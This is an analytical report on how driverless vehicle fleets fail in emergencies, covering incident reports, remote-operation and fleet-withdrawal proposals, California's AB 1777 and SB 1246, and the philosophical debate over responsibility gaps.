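A car that has stopped itself may need a person's help to get moving again. European Union rules let a fully automated car leave a minimal risk condition once its own self-checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a person's involvement. In Switzerland, if the car can't restart by itself, only a driver on the spot may move it. These rules make sense for a single car with a broken sensor, but when a network failure strands a whole fleet, they could leave each car waiting for a person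 who has no way to reach it.

Kröger and Brettin list what can go wrong when a remote operator tries to improve a car's position. The link may drop halfway and leave the car somewhere worse, a damaged car may swerve into the next lane, and drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move. Sometimes both staying and moving are unacceptable. They suggest keeping cars off roads where the only possible stop is unacceptable. Their analysis rests on two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, who worked through five of the nearly 30 reasons for stopping, so it identifies difficulties but not how often they arise. It also covers only privately owned cars, and they note that the hard shoulder may not have enough room for fleets.

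### Eleven incidents

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles that got in people's way and sorts them by the part of the system that fell short. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a picture of the scene, planning picks a path through it, and control steers and brakes the vehicle to follow that path.

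| Incident | Where the survey places the failure |
|---|---|
| Car without headlights moves off briefly during a police stop | control |
| Delivery robot blocks a fire engine | perception, planning |
| Cars stop suddenly and cause accidents | control, planning |
| Car blocks police on their way to a mass shooting | control, planning |
| Cars drive through emergency scenes and into fallen wires | perception |
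| Car drives away from officers during a stop | perception, control |
| Car drags a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit | perception, control |
| Robotaxis repeatedly stop in lanes and block buses and trams | control, planning |
| Cars pull over in a storm and partly block traffic | planning |
| About ten cars stop together in North Beach, San Francisco | control |
| Car blocks an ambulance in Austin | perception, planning |

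The survey concludes that stopping is not the same as being safe and that cars need to cooperate with the people who direct traffic. The table broadly supports this, but it can't show how common such cases are or which part of the software is weakest. Tandon and colleagues concede that the sample is small because there is no central reporting system. Some of the rows also describe cars that should have stopped but drove through emergency scenes instead.

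The "control" label also leaves out important detail. Cruise, which ran the cars in North Beach, said at the time that a music festival had overloaded the mobile network. If so, the steering and brakes were not the cause, and this row comes closest to a fleet losing its operator.

In the pedestrian case, the Cruise car hit the woman, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it. It should have stayed where it was, since trying to leave the traffic lane added to her injuries. The survey wrongly blames the sudden stop for making matters worse, and the case counts against its argument.

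### The ambulance in Austin

At about 1:40 a.m. on Sunday 1 March 2026, police in Austin, Texas, received a call about a man shooting at people outside a bar on Sixth Street. Around 2 a.m., a Waymo on its way to pick up a nearby passenger, Matthew Turnage, stopped sideways across the road in front of an ambulance. Turnage filmed it. He later said it had blocked emergency vehicles for a couple of minutes, according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*.

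Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin 6th Street shooting*) that the car had identified a blocked road, begun a U-turn, and "briefly yielded" when an ambulance appeared mid-turn. The survey calls this a fallback stop. If Waymo is right, the car was following the ordinary rule of giving way to an ambulance and was not in a minimal risk condition. That rule works for a car at the side of the road but not for one stopped across it. The video fits either account, since the car inches forward without clearing the way.

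The car had not lost its operator either. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes an officer who appears to talk to the company through the car's outside speaker before he gets in and drives it off. The Daily Dot instead reports that the officer got the company to move it to a parking garage. In both versions, somebody at Waymo was reachable, but the officer still had to intervene to get the car moved.

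Robert Luckritz, who heads the local ambulance service, said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the car had affected any patient's outcome. He may well be right, since more than 20 units and other resources responded. But the 57-second figure can only be the first crew's response time, and it doesn't measure how long the blocked ambulance waited some twenty minutes later.

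In July, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the industry that the agency had identified a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Carrier Management (2026) quotes him calling the inability to respond properly a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use that phrase when a system works as specified but the specification isn't good enough. If Morrison meant it that way, a company can't answer him by showing that nothing malfunctioned. Developers could look for the problem before release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a proposal for deciding when a driverless system is ready for the road, lists "impeded progress" among its twelve criteria, separately from the risk of collision.

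### A floor under the minimal risk condition

Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition itself to set a higher standard. In a 2022 essay for Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, he distinguishes the condition a car can reach, given everything that has gone wrong, from the condition people should expect it to reach. The expected condition allows for the road and the vehicle's mechanical parts, but not for weaknesses in the driving system.

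Smith's examples show the difference between the stop a system can attain and the stop expected of it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same holds if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car can still roll to a free shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be the best the system can manage, but Smith counts it as a failure of the driving system because it falls short of the expected condition. By this standard, a car that ends its trip must at least stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

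Smith argues that Level 4 loses its meaning without such a floor. If the minimal risk condition is whatever a system can achieve, every system achieves it, including one that can only stop where it is. That design has long been the textbook example of Level 3. A floor would also prevent a company from lowering the standard for its own cars by leaving out a backup power supply.

Smith concedes that it is hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, and asks which side a brake actuator belongs on. A lost link raises the same difficulty, because the essay doesn't place the mobile network on either side. A car that stops in its lane because it has lost its signal meets the minimum standard if phone masts are part of the driving environment, but fails it if the car's dependence on them is a weakness of the driving system. The second reading fits Smith's reasoning better, since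 a human driver needs no phone signal to pull over.

The more serious objection, from the Cruise case, is that a floor that rewards cars for leaving the lane could encourage companies to make them move when they should stay put. Smith would presumably answer that regulators would use the floor to grade outcomes, not to dictate manoeuvres, so a blinded car should stay where it is and take the failing mark. That works in theory, but a company graded on lane stops has a motive to reduce them. In a crowded district, the exception for road conditions might also apply so often that the rule has little effect, because several hundred cars won't find several hundred free spaces. Smith has since written, with regret, that SAE may soon weaken the term to "mitigated risk condition".

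### Remote driving only where the car can stop by itself

Brettin and colleagues propose that a remote operator should drive or guide a car only where the car could carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself if the link dropped at that moment. Under this rule, an operator should not guide a robotaxi into a construction site unless the car could find a safe place to stop among the barriers without help.

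Under the proposal, companies wouldn't need a guaranteed connection, which is a practical advantage. They now choose areas for remote driving largely by measuring the network, but measurements can't guarantee a connection. One of the four researchers works for Vay, a remote driving company with something to lose from the proposal.

The drawback is that a remote driver could take a car beyond what its software can handle only where a separate system could stop it safely. Someone would have to build that system for the very places that engineers excluded because they were too difficult. A cheaper approach is for the remote driver to keep enough clear road ahead for the car to brake. With gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 32 metres from 50 km/h. This protects whatever is in front of the car but not the driver behind.

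The proposal is hardest to apply in emergencies. Brettin and colleagues suggest that driving a car outside the limit might be justified to rescue people from a disaster or a war zone, but they leave the details for later work. Somebody would have to decide, probably within minutes, that staying is more dangerous than risking a dropped link, and the rule offers little guidance for that decision.

### Backups that fail differently

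Kröger and Brettin recommend that cars carry backups of a different design from the main system. They draw this lesson from nuclear power stations, which install different makes of emergency diesel generator. With the made-up figures used earlier for shared faults, a car with two identical computers would lose both about once every 27 years. If using a different design for the second computer cut the shared part of the risk from a tenth to a hundredth, the car would lose both about once every 250 years.

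The German research project UNICAR*agil* built cars with a separate emergency stop system called Safe Halt. During normal driving, the main system keeps producing an emergency path with a speed limit for each stretch, and Safe Halt follows that path if the main system fails. Because the main system plans the path, Safe Halt would presumably repeat its errors, such as stopping in a cycle lane that the main system had mistaken for a shoulder.

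A fully independent backup would avoid this, but engineers would have to develop, test and maintain two systems and decide which one to follow when they disagree. Using different computers also doesn't help when a vehicle loses its link. A fleet needs a different kind of connection for that, such as a satellite link alongside the mobile network. Smith raised the question of whether Waymo has one but had not asked the company.

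### Police gestures and manual overrides

A car that could follow an officer's hand signals would not need a link or a remote assistant. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels about eight metres in that time, which is tolerable, but misreading some 30 signals in every thousand is more worrying. The tests were also done in controlled conditions with a limited set of standard gestures, and nobody knows how well the system works in smoke or when the officer is half hidden. Some commercial robotaxis already respond to police gestures, according to a review by the inspection company TÜV SÜD that the survey cites.

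The car has to work out who is making a gesture as well as what it means. If it obeys anyone in a bright vest, a prankster can send it the wrong way down a street, but if it requires a full uniform, it will ignore a passer-by waving traffic away from a collapsed bridge. Tandon and colleagues want the software to estimate its confidence in both the gesture and the person's authority, and to pass those estimates to the car's planning system. That is sensible, but an engineer still has to choose how confident the car must be before it acts on a gesture.

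The simplest remedy is to let a responder drive the vehicle. In Austin, an officer solved the problem this way within minutes, and an ambulance service spokesperson told Axios that the officer had followed established protocol. DeLatte (2026) reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building. Texas has since tightened its rules for robotaxi fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

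The main objection to letting emergency crews drive these vehicles manually is misuse. A thief could use the same controls to steal an empty car, and a drunk passenger might take the wheel. Kröger and Brettin treat protection against malicious or accidental use of the controls as a high priority. A company can require a code or a call to its staff before it unlocks the controls, but each check takes time, and the call won't go through if the network is down. A physical key, like the ones fire crews carry for lifts, would work without a signal, but someone could copy it.

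Misuse of an override seems a smaller worry than an ambulance that can't get through. Labour is the more serious limit, because an override moves only one car at a time and takes a responder away from the emergency. It also doesn't help with vehicles that have no steering wheel, such as Zoox's.

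## How a fleet is withdrawn and who commands it in an emergency

A police officer can clear one stalled robotaxi by driving it out of the way. Withdrawing several hundred together is harder because they all need the same kerbs, chargers and tow trucks, and several people may be giving orders about them at once.

### What runs out

If a district loses power and all 800 robotaxis in it pull over, they need 5.6 kilometres of free kerb, at about 7 metres each, in a city where parking is already scarce. The first cars find room, but later ones following the same rule end up at bus stops, across driveways or in the traffic lane.

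An operator can also run out of recovery crews. If it has ten trucks and each needs 45 minutes per car, they clear about 13 cars an hour. At that rate, retrieving the 62 cars that Waymo recovered after the San Francisco blackout would take under five hours, but retrieving 800 would take 60. Both times assume that the trucks can drive freely. Cars whose batteries run flat in a jam add to the number that need retrieving. Cars that do get back to the depot may be unable to charge, because the same blackout can cut the depot's power.

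### Starting early and returning in waves

Waymo parked its cars that evening and brought them back in waves, but it didn't pause the service until three and a half hours after the power failed. An operator can pause sooner if it decides beforehand when to suspend new bookings. The trigger might be a report that 50,000 homes have lost power, or five minutes in which cars send more requests than the remote assistants can answer. Passengers already on board finish their trips, so if a trip lasts 20 minutes, most of the fleet is empty within half an hour.

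A fixed trigger will sometimes suspend the service for an outage that ends ten minutes later, and it will do so when trains have stopped and people want a ride. But a manager who has to decide on the spot has a strong incentive to wait. Waymo's staff blamed their late decision partly on the power company's optimistic estimates, which would not have affected a trigger based on the number of homes without power.

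Sending the cars home in waves need not take longer than recalling them all at once. Suppose the operator has 800 cars, each a 20-minute drive from one of two depots, and each depot has one gate that admits a car every 30 seconds. Together the gates admit four cars a minute, so 800 cars need 200 minutes to get in. If they all set off immediately, the last one enters 220 minutes after the order. If the operator instead sends 80 cars every 20 minutes, each wave clears the gates as the next arrives, and the last car also enters after 220 minutes. Recalling all the cars at once creates a queue of up to 800 outside the depots, while sending them in waves keeps it to 80 at most. Cars waiting for their turn to leave stay parked at the kerb, which is easier while kerb space is still available. Starting the withdrawal at 3 p.m. instead of 6 p.m. brings the last car in at 6:40 p.m. instead of 9:40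 p.m.

Some cars will get stuck on the way, and the remote assistants have to decide which to help first. A car outside a fire station should come before an empty one in a side street. The company knows where its cars are but not where ambulances are going. The city's dispatchers have the ambulance routes but don't know where the cars are, so triage works much better if either shares its information with the other.

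Extra assistants can come from an on-call list or, if the emergency affects only one city, from quieter cities. A backup connection, such as a satellite link, could carry the order to withdraw the fleet even if it were far too slow for remote assistance. An assistant needs camera images to judge a blocked junction, but an order to pull over is a very short message.

### Unity of command

Emergency managers follow a rule called unity of command, under which each person or unit answers to one superior, even when many people could give orders. The rule is part of the Incident Command System, which Californian fire agencies developed after the wildfires of 1970, when crews fighting the same fires had incompatible radios and unclear lines of authority. American emergency services now use the system for anything from a warehouse fire to a hurricane. A fire crew from the next county takes orders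 from one supervisor at the scene, and a police chief who wants the crew elsewhere has to make the request through the incident's commanders.

A private fleet has no such supervisor. During the San Francisco blackout, the mayor and the emergency department contacted Waymo separately while police officers dealt with cars on the street, and the company largely had to sort out the requests itself.

Under the Incident Command System, a liaison officer deals with outside organisations such as power companies, and a robotaxi company can send a representative to join them. This is an improvement, because the company then has one person to listen to. But unless a law requires the company to obey, the commander can only make requests of its representative, not give orders as she can to a fire crew.

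### The rules in force since July 2026

California's Assembly Bill 1777 supplies part of that law. Its emergency duties, set out in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw), have applied since 1 July 2026. They fall on the "manufacturer", which here means the permit holder and so is usually the fleet operator as well.

The company must keep a free telephone line for emergency officials, and a person must answer within 30 seconds. In December, a member of San Francisco's staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Each car must also have a voice device that lets an official standing beside it reach a person within 30 seconds. The limit covers only how quickly someone answers, so a company can meet it and still take an hour to move the car.

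The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, "or" cause it to move as the official directs. The "or" leaves unclear whether a company needs all three abilities or only one. If it needs all three, remote assistance alone is not enough, because the car's software could reject what the official wants. If one is enough, a company that can only immobilise its cars complies, even though this does not help when a car has already stalled across a junction. The purpose of the section favours the stricter reading, but a company could argue for the looser one.

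Section 38751 also requires companies to give police and firefighters access to the manual override and training in how to use it. The duty applies only to cars that have an override, so a company can avoid it by building a car without one. Goods vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the rules on voice devices and overrides but still need the telephone line.

A company must certify that it complies before the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) will renew or expand its permit. For driverless testing permits, the DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires a published plan that explains to first responders how to approach a car, cut its power and free its passengers. The plan must enable them to remove the car from the road with or without the company's remote staff, whom they may be unable to reach if the phones stop working.

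### The emergency geofence

An emergency geofence is an electronic order from a public authority for automated vehicles to leave or avoid an area. Under section 38751, an official can name the area by an address, a junction or coordinates, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The rule sets no deadline for the cars to be gone, so if the streets are full, they may still be there an hour later without the company breaking the rule.

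Such an order clears an area but leaves the company to choose where the cars go. If the fire department clears one district, the cars will probably move to the next, which the police may be about to close. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can all issue these orders, and section 38751 has no rule for what happens when two of them conflict. This departs from unity of command, under which the fleet would answer to one superior. A city could fix this by agreeing internally that only its emergency operations centre sends geofences, though this would cause some delay for the officer at the scene.

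Local governments also have to prepare in advance. Once an official notifies a company that they want to send it geofences, the company has 30 business days, or six weeks, to explain how, so a county that first asks on the day of a flood may not get an answer until well after the flood is over.

The California DMV changed its rule on how a geofence ends before adopting it. The draft published for comment (California DMV, 2025) required vehicles to stay out until the agency that issued the order allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond AB 1777, and the department agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the adopted rule, the official sets an initial duration and may extend it. If the official is too busy to extend it or cannot get through, the district reopens to the cars when the time runs out, whereas it would have stayed closed under the draft.

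### What changes in 2028

AB 1777 did not require companies to send anyone to a stalled car, as Cal Cities' *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) noted in support of a second bill, SB 1246. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it becomes operative on 1 July 2028.

Under the new law, companies must immediately send a "local incident technician" when they learn of a crash or a blocked road, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must be able to drive the car away or tow it, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). If the whole fleet fails, the company must tell local governments and their dispatchers where its vehicles are and what condition they are in. That would give dispatchers the list they lacked in December. Companies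 must also acknowledge each geofence order within two minutes.

CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), a digest of the law, describes a further duty to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. The effect of this duty depends largely on how that maximum is counted. In the earlier queue model, 40 assistants can hold 40 sessions at a time, while up to 640 cars wait for one. Requiring capacity for 40 sessions would change nothing, and capacity for 640 would be useless without more assistants.

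The law doesn't set a deadline for a technician to arrive. The DMV has until 1 July 2028 to issue guidelines, so companies may not learn what counts as a reasonable time until the day the duty begins. An early version of the bill was stricter, and in the spring *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from Senator Cortese's office, still promised responders that someone would be on site within 10 minutes.

Cities can sue, and they keep the money. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, and $5,000 for other violations. Because the 30 minutes start with that request, the Waymo that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the blackout would have exposed the company to the higher fine only if somebody had asked for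 a technician in the first ten. The higher fine would not have applied to the car in Austin, which was in the way for a couple of minutes.

The fines are also small. Even if all three known obstructions of emergency crews in the blackout had qualified, the higher fines would have totaled at most $30,000. Companies may worry more about the quarterly figures they must give the DMV, because the department will publish a summary for each company by name.

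### Texas, Washington and San Francisco

A 2025 Texas law requires companies to give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan must explain how to reach the company's support staff, get a vehicle off the road and tell whether it is driving itself. Like California's plans for first responders, it is mainly a manual for handling one vehicle, so a crew following it would still have to deal with 800 cars one at a time.

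At the federal level, the main document is NHTSA's July 2026 letter to developers, in which Jonathan Morrison also complained of cars that failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reads the letter as aimed at Waymo, which then operated driverless cars in 11 American cities. NHTSA planned to meet developers by the end of July to collect solutions, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The letter is a warning and sets no response times, though it carries some weight because the agency also said it would keep using its enforcement powers.

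Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in August that would go further. According to The Legal 500, H.R. 10033 would require standard guides for responders and a 24-hour hotline, and it would give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how vehicles must support emergency crews. A national standard would spare fire departments from learning a different procedure for every company. The bill is unlikely to advance in this Congress, though its provisions could end up in a larger transport bill.

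After the blackout and the Fourth of July, San Francisco asked for more than these measures provide, above all for proof that companies can handle large incidents. The DMV expects applicants for testing permits to describe how they rehearse their incident plans, for instance with dry runs, but a description is weaker evidence than a drill in which city staff send a geofence for a real district and count the cars still there 20 minutes later.

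### An earthquake that takes down the network

Suppose a strong earthquake hits San Francisco on a weekday afternoon and knocks out most of the cell towers. A fire commander wants every robotaxi out of a district where gas mains are burning. Her order has to reach the company, the company's instruction has to reach the cars, and the cars need open streets to leave. AB 1777 sets a deadline only for the company to send its instruction.

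A commander with a satellite phone may well reach Waymo's remote staff, who work far from San Francisco. They send the instruction within two minutes, which satisfies the law, but the cars in the burning district have no signal and never receive it. From 2028 the commander will also get an acknowledgement, which could mislead her because it confirms only that the company has the order.

| Duty | What it depends on | With the local masts down |
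|---|---|---|
| Hotline answered in 30 seconds | a working phone at the scene | only callers with another connection get through |
| Voice device in the car | the car's own link | probably silent |
| Geofence order | both the official's link and the cars' | the company can comply while the cars stay |
| Manual override | a responder at the car | works if it unlocks without the network |
| Notice of where the fleet is (from 2028) | recent data from the cars | last known positions |
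| Local technicians (from 2028) | a request and open roads | late, or on foot |

The override does best in this test, but it is also the slowest remedy for a large fleet. The California DMV's rules come closest to addressing the underlying problem. They require companies with driverless testing permits to monitor their cars over a redundant communications network and to describe what the cars will do if the link degrades or is lost. But the second network may share the first one's power supply, and each company writes its own description.

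Even cars that received the order could drive back into danger. If the commander set the geofence for four hours and then lost her connection, she could not extend it, and the district would reopen to the cars while the mains were still burning. The DMV's original draft would have kept them out until someone lifted the order. If nobody remembered to lift it, they might have been kept out for days after the fire was over, but in an earthquake that is clearly the better risk to take.

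The most promising measure is a rule stored in each car in advance, which the car follows without a message when it loses its link and its sensors register strong shaking. The rule might have the car drop its passengers at the nearest open space and then park away from bridges, hospitals and fire stations. The car would have no information about which streets had collapsed, and engineers can't test the rule against a real earthquake before they need it. But the rule would already be in every car, and no geofence could reach them all that afternoon.

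### One command for the whole fleet

A company that can send a geofence order to all its cars in two minutes can presumably stop them all too. A fleet-wide stop command restores a good deal of control when, for example, a faulty update makes cars misread red lights. Staff can't deal with 3,000 of them one by one, and every minute the cars keep driving adds to the danger.

The command is also a single point of failure, a component whose failure or misuse disables everything that depends on it. In August 2023, false radio stop signals halted trains in Poland. An employee could also halt a fleet by mistake, for instance by selecting the whole city instead of one district.

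Geofences already carry some of this risk. An official can send one by any "commonly available" method, and section 38751 contains no procedure for checking that the sender is genuine. The two-minute deadline leaves little time to call back. Companies and agencies would be wise to agree on codes or dedicated numbers during the six weeks of preparation. But each added check can also delay or block a genuine order, especially when the person who knows the code is off duty.

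A forged order to stop at once would leave cars in the traffic lanes, which is worse than the nuisance of a forged order to leave a district and park. Stopped cars also need a working link to start again, so if staff stop 800 cars just before the masts fail, the cars may stand there until somebody drives each one away. An operator should therefore have a fleet-wide command that normally tells cars to park. Staff should keep the immediate stop for faults that make a moving car more dangerous than a stationary one, and two people should have to confirm it.

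### Objections to local control

Companies that run fleets in many cities generally prefer one set of state or federal rules to dozens of local ones. Their argument is fair for equipment, since a car can't carry a different voice device for each county. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, suggests federal law may override California's requirement for such a device, because NHTSA regulates vehicle design. The argument is weaker for geofences, because a police officer can close a street to all human drivers without consulting a carmaker, and it is hard to see why driverless cars should be an exception.

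The think tank Reason Foundation criticised two provisions of an early draft of SB 1246 in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. One would have required technicians to respond within 10 minutes regardless of distance or traffic. The other would have required one remote worker for every three vehicles, a ratio Reason called disconnected from measures such as how often cars request help. Neither provision appears in the digest of the signed law. The union SEIU California sponsored the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and unions have an interest in rules that create jobs.

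A ratio of one assistant for every three cars would have worked in an emergency, although Reason is right that the number of requests matters more than the number of cars. In the queue model's severe case, 40 assistants left 640 of the 800 cars stopped. With about 267 assistants, no car would have to wait for one to become free, and 160 cars would be stopped at any moment, each for a minute. The drawback is the cost, because Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty in February instead of about 70, and nearly all of them would have had nothing to do on an ordinary day.

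Withdrawing cars early achieves much of the same effect with the existing staff, but cities have the least say over this measure. AB 1777 defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which covers a fire or an earthquake but not a fireworks show that the city announced months earlier. An official who saw crowds building around the Presidio on the evening of the Fourth of July would therefore have had no clear power to order the robotaxis away until something went wrong.

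## The argument that nobody is responsible

When a fleet fails in an emergency, the law can make a company pay whether or not anyone did wrong. Blame is harder to assign, because it seems unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. Some philosophers conclude that certain machines create a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should be blamed for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

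### Matthias's argument

The best-known version comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can fairly be blamed for what a machine does only if that person knows enough about its behaviour and has enough control over it.
2. With a machine that keeps learning while in use, no person has enough of either.
3. So nobody can fairly be blamed for what such a machine does.

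Matthias supports the first premise with examples. People blame the user who burns a house down with an ordinary candle, but they blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes, since no user expects that or can control it. They blame nobody if a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician is steering it from Earth, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody was at fault, and society bears the loss.

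For the second premise he imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually get close to the shortest possible waits. But the manufacturer could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. It also could not have removed such errors beforehand, because the lift learns by trial and error. Even if the manufacturer knows that 97 percent of lifts perform almost perfectly, it can't predict what this one will do on a given day.

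Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines, so morality and law will have to find a way to deal with the gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

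The argument is still used. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies it to software agents that hire people through job platforms, where the hired person may not know that the errand is part of a crime.

The argument needs adjusting before it fits a fleet. Each of the three buses in the invented flood followed a fixed rule and learned nothing that night, yet none came to point 3, where most of the district was waiting. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a gap doesn't require learning, because a large enough tangle of people and ordinary systems can also produce one. For a fleet, the second premise should therefore be that no person has enough knowledge of, or control over, what the machines do together. To test the argument, suppose that a man waiting at point 3 dies of cold.

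### What somebody should have known

The first premise is plausible only if "knowing enough" includes what a person should have known. Otherwise, anyone could escape blame by not asking questions. An engineer should foresee that a radio might fail in a flood. If the engineer who wrote the buses' auction never considered what a bus would do without a working radio, that ignorance was negligent.

Some people also have duties because of their jobs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before taking off, the pilot has to check that the aircraft's systems will allow him to do what he ought to do, or have others check for him. The designers must make such a check possible. Similarly, Giubilini points out in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that professional obligations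 in medicine exist before anyone considers using AI tools. In the same way, a city's emergency manager owed the people at point 3 a workable plan before the city had any driverless buses. That duty includes finding out, by telephone or by sending someone, whether a bus has come.

Matthias's best answer is that negligence needs a standard of reasonable care, and nobody has settled one for systems like these. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who doubts that the usual legal assumptions about what people can foresee hold when a system behaves unexpectedly. There is some support for this doubt, because the number of possible link failures grows quickly with the size of the fleet. Three buses have three radio links between them, so there are eight patterns of working and broken links, and an engineer could try them all in a morning. Ten buses have 45 links and about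 35 trillion patterns.

But reasonable care only requires an engineer to try the obvious kinds of pattern, and "one bus goes silent" must be among the most obvious. So for the missing bus, negligence is a good answer to Matthias's argument. It works less well for the crowd that the metro and the drones drew to point 3, because unless somebody had the job of testing all three systems together, no one person neglected to do it.

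### The decision to put it on the street

Even if nobody could control events during the flood, somebody decided months earlier to rely on the buses. Philosophers compare such cases to drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but he was sober when he started drinking and knew that he would drive. People blame him for the crash because he decided to drink, even if he couldn't have known which pedestrian he would hit.

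Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, extend this to cases where the one who does the harm is not the one to blame. If you sabotage someone's car, you are to blame for the crash even if you were nowhere near it. So they look for blame among a machine's "enablers", the people who design, build and regulate it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a car company's manager, or the head of a road safety agency, who allows a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Both could have acted differently and can fairly be blamed. The case against the developers is weaker, since they have less say in the decision.

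A fleet operator is also in a weak position to claim that it lacked control. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, report Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people adopt autonomous technologies to gain control. Centrally dispatched robotaxis fit this argument well.

The best reply is that relying on an unpredictable system can be the right decision. Suppose that in a flood, human drivers could reach 70 of a city's 100 pick-up points and driverless buses could reach 95, but nobody can predict which five the buses will miss. A manager who chooses the buses knows they will leave some people behind, but she has chosen well. If a man dies at one of the missed points, she has to explain her decision to his family, but she doesn't deserve blame for his death. She would deserve it if she had sent the buses out with no arrangement for finding the points they missed, because that was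 a separate decision and an easy one to get right.

The conclusion that nobody is to blame can be true, and it is most convincing when no deployer is left. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. A bus fleet is far from this case because it needs depots, permits and cleaning staff.

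### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that holding someone responsible involves several flexible practices, and that when people can't use one, they can usually use another. The dead man's family may find nobody who deserves resentment, but they can still demand that the bus company explain itself and put things right. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) also traces the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to the machines.

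A defender of Matthias can accept most of this, because his conclusion was about blame. The family can demand an explanation and still have nobody to blame.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks try to show that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which blame for what a machine did is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, and there is no gap.

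This argument works against their definition but not, I think it fair to say on Matthias's behalf, against every definition.

There is no contradiction if a responsibility gap is a harm that only seems to call for blame, and the family at point 3 have certainly suffered such a harm. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, blame seems called for because people picture a human dispatcher who sent two buses to one stop and none to another, and transfer their anger to the machine. They suggest that a young child, whom nobody blames, is the better comparison. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept into epistemic gaps, which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

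In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks why anyone should worry about such gaps if they do occur. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer several reasons. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to be careful, victims may go without compensation, and anger with no proper target may turn on a scapegoat. Insurance can compensate victims, and fines can replace some of the incentive. Scapegoating is the best reason to worry, because it adds a second injustice to the first. Money also doesn't help a family make sense of what has happened to them, and *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can do so.

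Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some gaps in responsibility will occur and compare them to the collapse of a well-built bridge. In their view, if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed, a death may be nobody's fault without that being a moral problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but object that this lets engineers decide what is feasible, and therefore when engineers are to blame. They point out that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what a reasonable doctor would do.

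Nyholm and Lang suggest that people involved with opaque medical software should voluntarily take some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. A bus company could do the same after the flood. This would matter to the family if the company also let someone else decide what it owed them.

### Four gaps

Most of this debate is about blame, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call culpability. They argue that people lose more than the ability to blame someone when automated systems go wrong, and they distinguish four responsibility gaps.

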